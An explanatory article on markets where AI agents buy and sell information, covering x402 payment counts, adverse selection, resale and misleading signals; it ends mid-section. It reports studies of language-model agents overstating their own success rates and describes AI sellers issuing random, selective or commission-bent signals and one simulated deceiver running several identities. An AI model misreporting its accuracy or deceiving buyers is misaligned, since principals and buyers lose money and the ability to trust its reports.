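# Information markets among AI agents and the incentives to sell misleading signals

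## What AI agents buy when they buy information

In an information market, sellers supply data, answers, advice or forecasts for a price. Newspapers, credit bureaus, consultants and weather services have long sold information to people and firms. Since 2025 some of the buyers have been AI agents, programs built on large language models that carry out multi-step tasks for a person or an organisation (the agent's *principal*) and may have a small budget to spend on them. Some of the sellers are agents too. A buyer often pays before it knows whether the information is useful, and a seller who knows this may profit from delivering something careless or false.

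A *signal* is anything a seller delivers that could change the buyer's belief about a fact that matters to a decision. Suppose a shipping company's agent is deciding whether to insure a cargo against a storm. It could buy data that it interprets for itself, such as pressure readings from buoys along the route. It could buy an answer, which contains the seller's interpretation, or advice ("insure this voyage"), which also contains the seller's guess about what the buyer wants. Or it could buy a forecast, which is a statement about a future event, ideally with a probability. Real products mix these types. For example, a page of search results is data, but its ranking is advice about what to read first. The differences matter because each type can mislead the buyer in a different way. A seller can invent or omit data, and advice can serve somebody other than the buyer. A forecast can be wrong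 too, but the buyer can check it against what happened once the forecast date arrives.

### One purchase, step by step

The most widely used protocol for such purchases is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It builds the payment into an ordinary web request. The name comes from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which had sat almost unused since the 1990s. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) has as its running case an agent that queries a weather service for 0.01 USDC, about one cent (USDC is a digital token that its issuer pegs to the dollar). With the shipper's agent as the customer, and following the sequence in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025), the purchase runs like this:

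1. The agent sends a normal web request for the storm outlook on its route.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402 and its terms: the price, the token it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount, and the agent repeats the request with the signature attached. A *facilitator*, a third party that handles settlement, verifies the signature, submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the network fee.
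4. The server returns the storm outlook and a receipt.

No person approves the payment, and no step compares the outlook with the weather. The protocol also gives the buyer little recourse. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes x402's three payment schemes: a fixed price, a maximum against which the seller charges actual use, and a prepaid deposit that the buyer draws down with signed vouchers. Under all three, the buyer's signature and the seller's own accounts determine what the seller receives, and none withholds the money if the seller fails to deliver. A fixed-price payment is irreversible, and any refund is a separate transfer. Developers' repairs tend to protect the seller. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how software projects respond to payment faults and found that they block delivery until settlement succeeds.

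### What agents buy, and how much

Agents typically make small purchases as part of a larger software task. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, an investor's account, lists web scraping from Firecrawl at one cent a query, browser sessions from Browserbase and image generation from Freepik. An October 2026 report by the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis sorted payments by purpose. According to the summary in FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), calls to language models came first, followed by data and search (market prices, news digests, academic papers); code audits and financial intelligence were two further categories. An agent that calls a language model is often buying an answer, so by this classification, much of what agents buy through x402 is information.

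The same report counted more than 138 million cumulative x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that over 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. A month earlier, *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), published by TRM Labs, another blockchain analytics firm, had found 198.9 million settlements worth $52.7 million. It concluded that most of that value did not come from AI agents and that much of it was not commerce.

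The two counts differ partly because TRM Labs included three blockchains (Base, Solana and Polygon), whereas the 138 million payments are on Base alone. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, an academic census by Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), gives separate figures for two of the three blockchains.

| Count | Blockchains | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, as reported by Grigera Naón | Base | to the third quarter of 2026 | over 138 million | not given |
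| TRM Labs, by Hodge | Base, Solana, Polygon | from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana | same window | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Base | 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million |

Base and Solana together come to 186 million in the academic census, close to the TRM total. But differences in which blockchains are covered cannot fully explain why the counts disagree. The 136.7 million payments that Base had carried by late June and the 11.6 million payments of July add up to more than 148 million, yet Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, puts the Chainalysis figure at 138.5 million for the end of September. The firms must be using different rules for what counts as an x402 payment.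 They can do so because the 402 exchange takes place off the blockchain and, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains, the record it leaves on the blockchain looks like any other authorised USDC transfer. Analysts therefore identify x402 payments by the addresses of known facilitators, and their lists differ. For example, Ling and colleagues used 30 facilitators, while Jin and colleagues used 21.

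The larger disagreement is about who is paying. The x402 protocol doesn't require the payer to be an agent. A scheduled script, a load test or a person moving money between two of their own wallets produces the same record. Chainalysis studied x402 because its designers built it for commerce between agents, and the press took the count as a measure of that commerce. Hodge first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers, which left $25.62 million. Hodge then applied two tests for whether a payer was an agent. The permissive test kept payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. About $1.9 million (7.5% of the screened sum) passed the permissive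 test, and about $150,000 (0.6%) passed the strict one.

These tests probably miss some real agents, so the true figure could be higher than 7.5%. An agent that buys the same one-cent storm outlook every morning counts as a script because its payments never vary, and Hodge concedes this limitation. An agent that buys datasets at five dollars each also fails, and FintecDaily reports that payments above a dollar made up 95% of x402's value in early 2026.

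Still, Ling and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their academic census without trying to tell agents from scripts. They asked only whether money reached anyone outside the payer's own circle. They classed 21% of the payments on Base as fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group of wallets. In another 64%, payer and payee belonged to one cluster of linked wallets, which could mean fake trading or could be the bookkeeping of a company that runs wallets for its customers. Only 15% went to a party outside any cluster they could identify. Three wallets that paid themselves in November 2025 account for 27 million payments. Whoever inflates the count pays almost nothing, since facilitators cover the network fees, and those fees came to only about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments.

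The census puts the remaining independent trade between $188,000, the sum that demonstrably reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue, and $20.3 million. The catalogue gives some reason to favour the lower end, since its 25,163 listings on Base lead to only 811 distinct recipients, of whom 249 ever earned at least ten dollars. Jin and colleagues counted 84,314 "sellers" in a single month, but they counted any address that received a payment as a seller.

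The 138 million payments are recorded on a blockchain, but they are poor evidence that agents made 138 million purchases. Genuine purchases through this channel total perhaps hundreds of thousands to a few million dollars. Other channels are harder to see, because Firecrawl and its peers also take cards, and an agent that uses its principal's subscription leaves no public trace. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports that the Machine Payments Protocol, a rival protocol from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain firm Tempo, settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in spring 2026.

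### What a signal is worth

A price of one cent does not reveal whether the storm outlook was a bargain. For that the buyer needs the *value of information*: its expected payoff with the signal minus its expected payoff without it, before it pays the price. Where the payoffs are costs, let C(a, θ) be the cost of taking action a when the unknown fact turns out to be θ. The value of a signal s is then

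V = minₐ E[C(a, θ)] − Eₛ[ minₐ E[C(a, θ) | s] ]

The first term is the lowest expected cost the buyer can achieve with what it already knows. The second is the lowest expected cost it can achieve after seeing the signal, averaged over the signals it might see.

In a numerical version of the shipper's problem, a storm has probability 0.2 and causes a loss of 100 if it strikes an unprotected cargo. A hedge, such as insurance, costs 30 and removes the entire loss. Without a signal, the shipper's agent does not hedge, because sailing unhedged costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average, which is less than 30.

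A seller offers a warning that is right 80% of the time in either state: it sounds before 80% of storms and stays silent in 80% of calm spells. The four possible combinations have these probabilities:

| | Warning sounds | Warning silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Calm | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The warning sounds with probability 0.32, and a storm follows in half of those cases (0.16 out of 0.32). Sailing unhedged after a warning would therefore cost 50 on average, so the agent hedges for 30. Without a warning, the probability of a storm falls to about 0.06, and the agent sails unhedged. The expected cost is 0.32 × 30 = 9.6 for hedging plus 0.04 × 100 = 4 for storms the warning missed, or 13.6 in total. The warning cuts the expected cost from 20 to 13.6, so it is worth 6.4, the most the agent should pay for it. With a perfect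 warning, the agent would hedge only before actual storms, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the warning would be worth 14.

Between those two points the value rises in a straight line. For a warning that is right with probability q in either state, the value is 38q − 24 when q is above about 0.63. When q is between 0.5 (a coin toss) and that threshold, the warning carries some information but is worth nothing. At 60% accuracy, for example, a warning raises the probability of a storm from 0.2 to 0.27, but hedging only pays above 0.3, so the agent sails unhedged with or without the warning. The value also depends on the buyer. A shipper whose hedge costs 60 would ignore even the 80% warning, because its expected loss after hearing it is only 50.

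The formula implies that V is never negative for a buyer who knows how accurate a signal is, because the buyer can always ignore it. V could be negative if the buyer is wrong about the accuracy.

### When the buyer can check

An agent that pays up to 6.4 for the warning is relying on the 80% figure, which came from the seller. Its options depend on whether and when it can check the quality of what it bought.

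An AI agent can sometimes check information before paying for it. A buyer of a large dataset can examine a random sample of the rows, and a computer can verify a mathematical proof much faster than it could find one. Inspection is the natural remedy for misleading signals, but a buyer who has read the whole signal no longer needs to pay for it (the inspection paradox).

The storm warning belongs to a second case, in which the buyer can check the signal only later. When the ship arrives, both sides know whether there was a storm. An outcome that a signal can eventually be checked against is called the *ground truth*. It allows the buyer to tie payment to the result, or the seller to stake a deposit or a reputation on it. Half of an honest seller's warnings precede calm weather, so it takes a run of sales, rather than a single false alarm, to distinguish that seller from a fraud.

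Sometimes the buyer can never check the information it bought. If the shipper's agent takes advice to use one port rather than another, nobody learns how the voyage to the other port would have gone. If it buys a judgement about which of two contracts is more clearly worded, there may be no later outcome to check it against. Without knowing the truth, the buyer can still compare the report with what other sellers say about the same question, or test whether the delivered data have the statistical pattern that honestly reported data would have.

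Which of these cases applies depends on the cost of checking as well as on the nature of the fact. In the month that Jin and colleagues measured, the average x402 payment was 5.5 cents. A one-dollar check may be worth running on a warning that could save a cargo, but hardly on a low-stakes five-cent lookup, so agents leave much of the information they could check unchecked.

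## Adverse selection and the special difficulty of selling information

A buyer that does not check what it buys can still go by the average, and pay what information of that kind is usually worth. This habit can destroy a market, by an argument that the economist George Akerlof worked out for used cars. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, relied on four premises ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car):

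1. Cars that look alike differ in quality.
2. The owner of a car knows its quality, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale.
3. Because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, all cars sell at one price, which depends on that average.
4. A good car is worth more to its owner than a bad one, so the owner of a good car needs a higher price to part with it.

The owners of the best cars keep them when the price reflects average quality. This lowers the average quality of the cars still on sale, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too. Economists call this process *adverse selection*.

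Adverse selection can continue until no trade is left. In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which buyers value at 0.75p. That is always less than the price, so nobody buys.

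### Storm warnings from honest sellers and frauds

Suppose a share s of storm-warning sellers is honest. Their warnings are right 80% of the time, and each forecast costs them 3 to make. The other sellers are frauds who never look at the weather and warn at random on 32% of voyages. Honest sellers warn as often, so buyers cannot identify the frauds by how often they warn.

A storm follows half of the honest warnings but only 20% of the random ones. After a warning from an unknown seller, the probability of a storm is therefore 0.2 + 0.3s. Hedging pays only when this exceeds 0.3, which requires more than a third of the sellers to be honest. In that case the shipper's agent hedges whenever a warning sounds, and a purchase is worth

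V(s) = 0.32 × [100 × (0.2 + 0.3s) − 30] = 9.6s − 3.2

If a third of the sellers or fewer are honest, the agent ignores all warnings and V is zero. The formula averages the value of an honest seller's warning, which is 6.4, and that of a fraud's, which is −3.2 because the agent spends 30 on hedges that save it only 20 on average.

| Honest share s | Probability of a storm after a warning | Value of a purchase | Honest seller's profit at that price |
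|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 6.40 | 3.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 4.48 | 1.48 |
| 0.65 | 0.395 | 3.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.60 | −1.40 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0 | −3.00 |

If honest sellers can charge the full value, they cover their costs only while s is above about 0.65. If buyers bargain the price down to half the value, the threshold rises to 0.96. Below the threshold, honest sellers leave, buyers learn to expect only random warnings, and soon the frauds sell nothing either. The market then misses out on a gain of 3.4 for every warning an honest seller would have made.

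A market that starts above the threshold isn't safe. At s = 0.8 an honest seller earns 1.48 per sale and a fraud earns 4.48, since random warnings cost nothing to make. If anyone can open an account and start selling, new frauds will enter as long as the price is positive, and s will fall.

An honest seller also cannot prove that its information is good by charging more. A dishonest seller would sell nothing if it admitted what it was selling, so it loses nothing by charging the same high price.

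Some markets with hidden quality avoid this outcome. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) studies one seller who names a price and one buyer who accepts or refuses. In one of its examples, quality is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. Trade can still achieve two thirds of the gains that would arise if every worthwhile sale took place.

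In another example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller knows only whether it lies below a threshold t. If the buyer suspects that only sellers with bad news (quality below t) are willing to sell, sellers with good news find no acceptable price and don't sell, which makes the suspicion correct. Trade then achieves at most t² of the possible gains, or 1% when the probability of bad news is 10%. The same market has other equilibria with far more trade, so the outcome partly depends on what buyers expect.

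Their general theorem shows that, under certain conditions on how tastes and quality vary, trade achieves at least π²/(4e) of the possible gains, where π is the probability of the seller's worst possible signal and e is about 2.72. For π = 1/2 this is only 2.3%, so the theorem rules out total collapse but doesn't guarantee much trade. The bound also requires the worst goods to be worth something to buyers, so that a seller with bad news can still find a price. Random storm warnings are worth nothing, so the bound doesn't apply to a market that contains them.

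### Hidden quality, hidden effort and false claims

The fraudulent sellers in the storm market are incompetent, idle and dishonest at once. In practice these faults can occur separately, and they need different remedies.

Hidden quality exists before the sale, as when a forecaster has too few buoys. Adverse selection in the strict sense concerns only hidden quality, and a remedy has to help buyers tell good sellers from bad ones.

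Hidden effort concerns what the seller does once it expects to be paid. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called it the "moral factor". Arrow's example is fire insurance, which weakens the motive to prevent fires because the insurer cannot easily distinguish bad luck from carelessness. A shipper whose forecaster misses a storm has the same difficulty. A forecaster capable of 80% accuracy can still save 3 by skipping the work and sending a random warning. It saves the same amount whether the price is 4 or 40, so paying more does not help unless the payment depends on the result. Even a market with only competent sellers could therefore fail as badly as one full of frauds.

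A false claim is a statement the seller knows to be untrue, such as "80% accurate" when the seller's own records show otherwise. Akerlof pointed out that the harm from such dishonesty includes the loss of honest trade as well as the losses of cheated buyers. *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulation with language models, includes a market of this type in which one deceiver operates several seller identities.

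Many AI sellers that make wrong claims may believe them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 Python tasks and compared each model's predicted success with its actual success. Every model was overconfident, although the more capable Claude models were less so. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini agents were overconfident even after completing their tasks, estimating a success rate of 77% when the actual rate was 22%. Both results predate the current models, but they make it unsafe to assume that an AI seller knows its own quality. A penalty for lying would not deter a seller that sincerely overrates itself, and a buyer that hedges in response to that seller's random warnings loses as much as it would to a fraud.

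Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applied Akerlof's argument to the directories agents use to find one another. Two common standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let a provider list a skill and the format in which to request it. Neither has a field for how often the answers are right, what evidence supports the claim or when the claim expires. A provider that spends money on testing and better models therefore publishes the same advertisement as one that spends nothing, so Mittal expects reliable providers to stop spending. The damage grows when agents delegate to other agents. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right 61% of the time.

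This prediction is theoretical, since Mittal did not measure a market. It concerns effort as much as fixed quality, and it assumes that buyers have little to go on besides the advertisement. Akerlof had already listed other signs that buyers of ordinary goods rely on, including guarantees, brand names and licences.

### Inspection and copying

Information is hard to sell because a buyer cannot inspect it without acquiring it. This is the inspection paradox, which Arrow described. A buyer can test-drive a used car and hand it back if no sale follows, but the shipper's agent cannot judge tonight's outlook without reading it. Once it has read "storm likely", it can buy the insurance and refuse to pay for the outlook.

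Arrow also noted that buyers may instead go by the average value of that class of information in their past experience. This is Akerlof's third premise, and it fits information so well because of the inspection paradox. A car owner with nothing to hide can let a mechanic inspect the car, but an honest forecaster that lets a buyer inspect its forecast reveals it before the buyer has paid. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) proposed getting round this with buying agents that read the information and forget whatever they decline to buy.

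The other big difference is that information is easy to copy. A forecast that costs 3 to make costs almost nothing to deliver again, which at first helps honest sellers. If ten shippers on the same route each buy the warning, the seller needs only 0.3 from each to break even. Honest sellers then leave when the honest share falls to about 0.36, instead of 0.65.

Buyers can also copy the forecast. Arrow observed that a single purchaser can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost. Legal protection helps only partly, because it is hard to define the boundary between one item of information and a similar one, and because using information tends to reveal it. For example, competitors who see a well-informed shipper insure every cargo can guess its forecast.

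### What resale does to the seller

*Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2022) calculates how much the original seller can still earn when buyers can resell. In its simplest example, one seller has information that is worth 1 to each of two buyers. Pairs meet at random times, and a pair that trades splits the gain equally. If buyers cannot resell, the seller gets 0.5 from each of them, or 1 in total.

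If the two buyers can resell the information, then once one of them has it, the other can get it from either the original seller or the first buyer. A source that doesn't sell now may lose the sale to its rival, whereas the buyer loses only a little time by waiting. The price of this second sale therefore falls towards zero as meetings become more frequent. That makes the first sale harder too, because neither buyer wants to pay much to go first when the second will get the information almost for free.

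The seller can do better by refusing to deal with one buyer until the other has bought. The buyer chosen to go first gains nothing by waiting and pays 0.5, and the seller earns almost nothing after that. Ali and colleagues proved that the seller can't earn more than this if everyone's behaviour depends only on who already has the information. With n buyers, the seller receives one buyer's payment, which is 1/n of what it would earn if resale were impossible.

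In the storm example, the result means that sellers have little reason to collect good information. Suppose all sellers are honest, ten shippers value the warning at 6.4 each, and bargaining splits the value equally. Without resale the seller earns 32. With resale it earns 3.2, which barely covers the cost of 3. If an equally accurate forecast cost 10 to make, no seller would make it when buyers could resell it, even though it would be worth 64 to the shippers together. If only 90% of sellers are honest, a warning is worth 5.44 to each shipper, and the seller's half, 2.72, is less than the original cost of 3.

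The result is exact only in the limit of very frequent meetings. For the two-buyer example, the formula that Ali and colleagues give for the price of the last sale simplifies to

p = 1 / (2 + λ/r)

where λ is the rate at which each pair meets and r is the rate at which the parties discount the future. If r is read as the rate at which information goes stale, λ/r is the average number of times a given pair meets before the information becomes worthless. When λ/r is 1, the last buyer still pays a third of the value. At 10 it pays 8%, and at 100 about 1%. A price quotation that is useless within a second is therefore fairly safe from resale. A storm outlook that stays useful for a day is not, because software agents could find and pay one another many times in that day. A buyer that receives the same resold outlook from two sources may also mistake it for two independent forecasts.

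Ali and colleagues found a way for the seller to recover its full earnings without banning resale. The seller collects payments from all buyers but one before releasing any information. It then sells the information to the remaining buyer at the normal price, and afterward everybody else gets it for almost nothing. Buyers agree to prepay because whoever does not prepay has to buy first. The scheme requires buyers to see who has already paid, and Ali and colleagues suggest that a public blockchain could provide this record. They doubt that an automated contract could forbid resale, because it cannot detect copies traded elsewhere.

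Prepayment works in their model because everyone knows that the information is genuine. In a market with frauds, buyers would have to pay unconditionally before receiving anything, and a fraud could collect the same payments. A seller that uses prepayment to solve its resale problem therefore makes the buyers' quality problem worse.

### When neither side knows what the data are worth

Akerlof's second premise, that sellers know the quality of what they sell, is doubtful for much of the data trade. Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Neither Consent nor Property*, conclude that data transactions are often "not a textbook lemons market", because sellers frequently do not know what a dataset is worth to a particular buyer, and buyers cannot work it out from the outside. They base this on fieldwork in China between 2022 and 2025, which included more than 30 interviews with buyers, intermediaries and data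 holders, four months inside a research institute of the Shanghai Data Exchange, and legal work for two AI start-ups.

*Data Market Platforms* (2020) describes data marketplaces where sellers set prices without knowing how much buyers value the data, and buyers pay without knowing whether it will solve their problem. According to *What Is the Price of Data?* (2021), the same information can be worth vastly more to one service than to another.

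If sellers know as little about quality as buyers do, trade is a gamble, but there is no adverse selection. In Akerlof's model, owners who know no more about their cars than buyers do will sell for any price above 1, the average quality. Buyers will pay up to 1.5, so every car is sold if buyers have enough money. The same reasoning applies if every forecaster spends 3 on its forecast and none can tell whether its own warnings are good or random. A falling price cannot drive out the good forecasters in particular, because they do not know they are good, so s does not change. Warnings sell as long as 9.6s − 3.2 exceeds 3. Otherwise trade stops, but only because the average warning is not worth making.

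However, the interviews do not show that sellers and buyers are ignorant of the same things. Sellers mostly lack knowledge of how the buyer will use the information. A forecaster does not know whether a shipper's hedge costs 30, which makes the warning worth 6.4, or 60, which makes the warning worthless, but it may still know how many of its own buoys are broken. Zhang and Zhu themselves report that buyers of medical images judge a dataset by the offering hospital's rank. Buyers take rank as a sign of consistent scanning methods, complete records and a good supply of rare cases, and a hospital can know more about all of these than an outsider.

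Even a small advantage of this kind is enough to cause adverse selection. In Durvasula and Roughgarden's second example, the seller knows only whether quality is above or below a threshold, and trade can still nearly vanish. Their theorem also extends to markets where both sides have partial information. In those markets, the guaranteed amount of trade shrinks further if the buyer's most optimistic signal is rare.

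The fieldwork weakens the lemons diagnosis in another way. Zhang and Zhu found that sales of sensitive institutional data rarely closed, and that many sellers held back because they feared fines, damage to their reputation and personal blame if the data were misused. Low trade alone therefore does not show that hidden quality is the cause.

The other difficulties arise even when the seller does not know what its data are worth. A forecaster that cannot judge its own accuracy still knows whether it skipped the work, so the problem of hidden effort remains. The resale result of Ali and colleagues does not rely on hidden quality, because they assume that everyone knows the value of the information. Inspection becomes harder when neither side knows the value. *A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models* (2022) reports that free samples are the most common way for marketplaces to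 let buyers judge data, but the buyers Zhang and Zhu studied found that a sample does not show how well the full dataset covers rare cases.

Trade in bad information can continue when sellers are overconfident and buyers trust them, so the prediction that bad information empties the market does not hold as a general rule. A forecaster that believes its random warnings are 80% accurate will keep selling them, and a buyer that shares this belief will pay up to 6.4. Including the cost of needless hedges, that buyer is 9.6 worse off per voyage on average, even though the market looks healthy.

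## Misleading signals and when selling them pays

A signal is *misleading* if a buyer who takes it at face value, as the seller presents it, will believe or do something that the seller's own information does not support. Whether a forecast is misleading therefore does not depend on how the weather turns out. The buyer's loss alone is not enough to identify a misleading signal, because an overconfident forecaster can cost the shipper as much as a fraud does.

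Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lies, deceptive messages and damaging messages, which people conflate in everyday speech. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words. A message is deceptive if it leaves the listener with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. A message is damaging if another available message would have led the listener to a better decision. When there are only two possibilities, such as storm or calm, "further from the truth" means that the listener gives the true one a lower probability.

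A signal counts as misleading here if a buyer who took it at face value would form a false belief. This includes lies that deceive no one. If every forecaster overstates its accuracy by ten points and every buyer subtracts ten, the claims are false but the buyers' beliefs are correct (Sobel calls this puffery). It also includes true reports that deceive by omission, such as one that lists three alarming buoy readings and leaves out seven calm ones. Whether a particular buyer is deceived depends on how well it knows the seller.

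### Three hard cases

Under the definition used here, an honest forecast that turns out wrong is not misleading, because the seller's information supported it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms defines the term differently. In his account, which *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* summarises, a signal is misleading if it lowers the receiver's probability of the true state, and deceptive if the sender also benefits from sending it. An honest seller's false alarm is misleading by that definition, because it raises the buyer's probability of a storm from 0.2 to 0.5 when no storm is coming. The account works well for animal signals, where there may be no belief to examine, but in a market for forecasts it would class every honest seller who profits from a false alarm as deceptive.

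If a faulty buoy reports falling pressure and the seller passes on a warning in good faith, the warning is worthless but not misleading. It becomes misleading if the seller advertises 80% accuracy while its own log of past forecasts shows 60%, because the seller's information then contradicts its claim, even if it never checked the log. This matters for AI sellers because an operator can usually retrieve an agent's records, but establishing what the agent "believed" is much harder.

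A monopolist that sells stock-market information to many traders may earn more by deliberately adding noise to it, because traders who act on precise information move the price, and people who did not pay can then infer the information from the price. The monopolist may earn even more by giving each trader a copy with different noise, so that the errors average out in the price. Neither practice misleads traders who know how much noise they are buying. A storm seller could likewise add noise that lowers its warning's accuracy from 80% to 70%, and disclose this. By the earlier formula, the noisier warning is worth 38 × 0.7 − 24 = 2.6 to the shipper, and an informed shipper would pay less for it.

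### Five kinds of misleading signal

| Kind | What the storm seller delivers | What its own information supports |
|---|---|---|
| False report | "Storm likely" | The forecast indicated calm |
| True but selected facts | Readings from three buoys with falling pressure | Seven other buoys showed steady pressure |
| Overstated precision | A warning advertised as 80% accurate | Its records show 60% |
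| Noise sold as knowledge | A random warning | Nothing beyond the usual 20% chance of a storm |
| Advice bent by a side interest | "Insure this voyage" | Sailing unhedged is cheaper, but the insurer pays a commission |

A signal that contains real information can still harm a buyer if the seller overstates its precision. A shipper that believes a 60% accurate warning is 80% accurate hedges after every warning, and its expected cost rises from 20 to 21.2. Random warnings sold as 80% accurate raise that cost to 23.2.

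Selected facts are harder to object to, because each one is true and checking them does not reveal what the seller left out. Economists model this situation separately. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces these models to 1981 work by Grossman and Milgrom, which assumed that sellers can withhold information but cannot lie. In these models, a buyer can protect itself if it knows how much information the seller has. If a shipper knows there are ten buoys and receives three alarming readings from a seller who profits from alarm, it should assume that the other seven were calm. A seller with mixed readings would have to show them all to avoid that inference. But this protection fails if the buyer doesn't know how many readings exist, which is usually the case for an agent buying from an unfamiliar data service. Sobel points out that partial disclosure can then be the only equilibrium,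 because silence might just mean that the seller has nothing to add.

Bent advice is defined by the seller's motive, so it can take the form of any of the other kinds of misleading signal. A seller that earns a commission might invent a reading, report only the buoys with alarming readings, or exaggerate its accuracy. It might also confirm its own advice through other accounts it secretly runs.

### A seller with a commission

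Suppose an insurer pays the storm seller 5 for every hedge the shipper's agent buys. The seller charges the agent 3 per voyage and spends 3 to make each forecast. If it forecasts and reports honestly, it warns on 32% of voyages and earns 3 + 0.32 × 5 − 3 = 1.6 per voyage. If it skips the forecast and always warns, it earns 3 + 5 = 8 per voyage for as long as the agent believes the warnings.

| What the seller does | Average commission | Forecast cost | Seller's profit | Shipper's total cost |
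|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and reports honestly | 1.6 | 3 | 1.6 | 16.6 |
| Forecasts, but also warns after a fifth of its calm forecasts | 2.3 | 3 | 2.3 | 19.9 |
| Never forecasts and always warns | 5 | 0 | 8 | 33 |

A shipper that trusts the constant warnings pays 33 in total, including the signal's price of 3. That is 13 more than the 20 it would pay without any signal.

The seller gains 6.4 per voyage by switching from honesty to constant warnings: 3.4 in extra commission and 3 saved by no longer making a forecast. Banning commissions would therefore remove only about half of the incentive to mislead.

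Constant warnings are also easy to notice. An honest seller would warn five times in a row only about 0.3% of the time, so a buyer that keeps count should become suspicious within a week or two of daily sailings. The strategy in the middle row is safer for the seller. It warns on 46% of voyages, compared with 32% for an honest seller, and a buyer would need dozens of voyages to tell those rates apart. Even a shipper that knew the seller was using this strategy would have a slight reason to keep buying, since the shipper's total cost would still be just below 20.

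### Why messages carry less as interests diverge

In a single sale, a buyer that knows about the commission but can't check the forecast should ignore the warning. The seller wants the buyer to hedge whatever the weather, so if any wording led the buyer to hedge, the seller would use it on every voyage and it would carry no information. As a result, the shipper loses a useful forecast, and an honest seller with the same commission cannot find a buyer.

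Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. Cheap talk can carry some information when the two sides agree about part of the decision. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much. Their model fits a version of the problem in which the shipper chooses how much of the cargo to insure:

- The severity of the coming storm, ω, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Only the seller knows it.
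- The shipper chooses a level of cover, a, and would like it to match the severity. Its loss is (a − ω)².
- The seller would like slightly more cover than the shipper would. Its loss is (a − ω − b)², where b is its bias.

With a bias of 0.12, exact reports cannot last. If the shipper believed the reports, a seller that expected a severity of 0.30 would report 0.42. A shipper that anticipated this would subtract 0.12 from each report, so the seller would add 0.24, and so on.

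Vague reports can stay truthful even when the seller wants to exaggerate. Suppose the seller may only say "mild", for a severity below 0.26, or "severe", for anything above. The shipper then insures at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.13 or 0.63. A seller that expects a severity of 0.20 would like the shipper to buy cover of 0.32. "Mild" leads to cover 0.19 below that and "severe" to cover 0.31 above it, so the seller prefers the truth. At exactly 0.26 it would like cover of 0.38, which is halfway between the two levels, so either word suits it equally. Above 0.26 it prefers "severe", which is then true. The seller would still like to exaggerate a little, but the only exaggeration available is too large to benefit it.

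Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their general model has this form. The seller divides the possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. (Their proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired. The theorem itself was correct.) In the insurance example each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, and a division into N intervals is possible only if

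2bN(N − 1) < 1

A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, 0.04 allows four and 0.12 allows two. At 0.25 or more there is only one interval, so the seller's message carries no information.

These are upper limits, because there is always another equilibrium in which the seller's reports carry no information and the shipper ignores them. The bias also hurts the seller. At b = 0.12, its expected loss is about 0.05 with the two-word language, compared with 0.014 if the shipper knew the truth. So before it sees the weather, even a biased seller would prefer to be unable to lie, and it has a reason to accept some outside check on its reports.

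### How AI sellers talk

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) ran this game with eight language models as sellers and recorded 39,569 messages. Each model saw the true state, its bias and the payoff rule, then wrote a short message. A statistical program acted as the buyer and learned from the recorded messages which states went with which reports.

The table compares how much the models' messages reveal with the most they could reveal in equilibrium, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B because it broke the required format too often.

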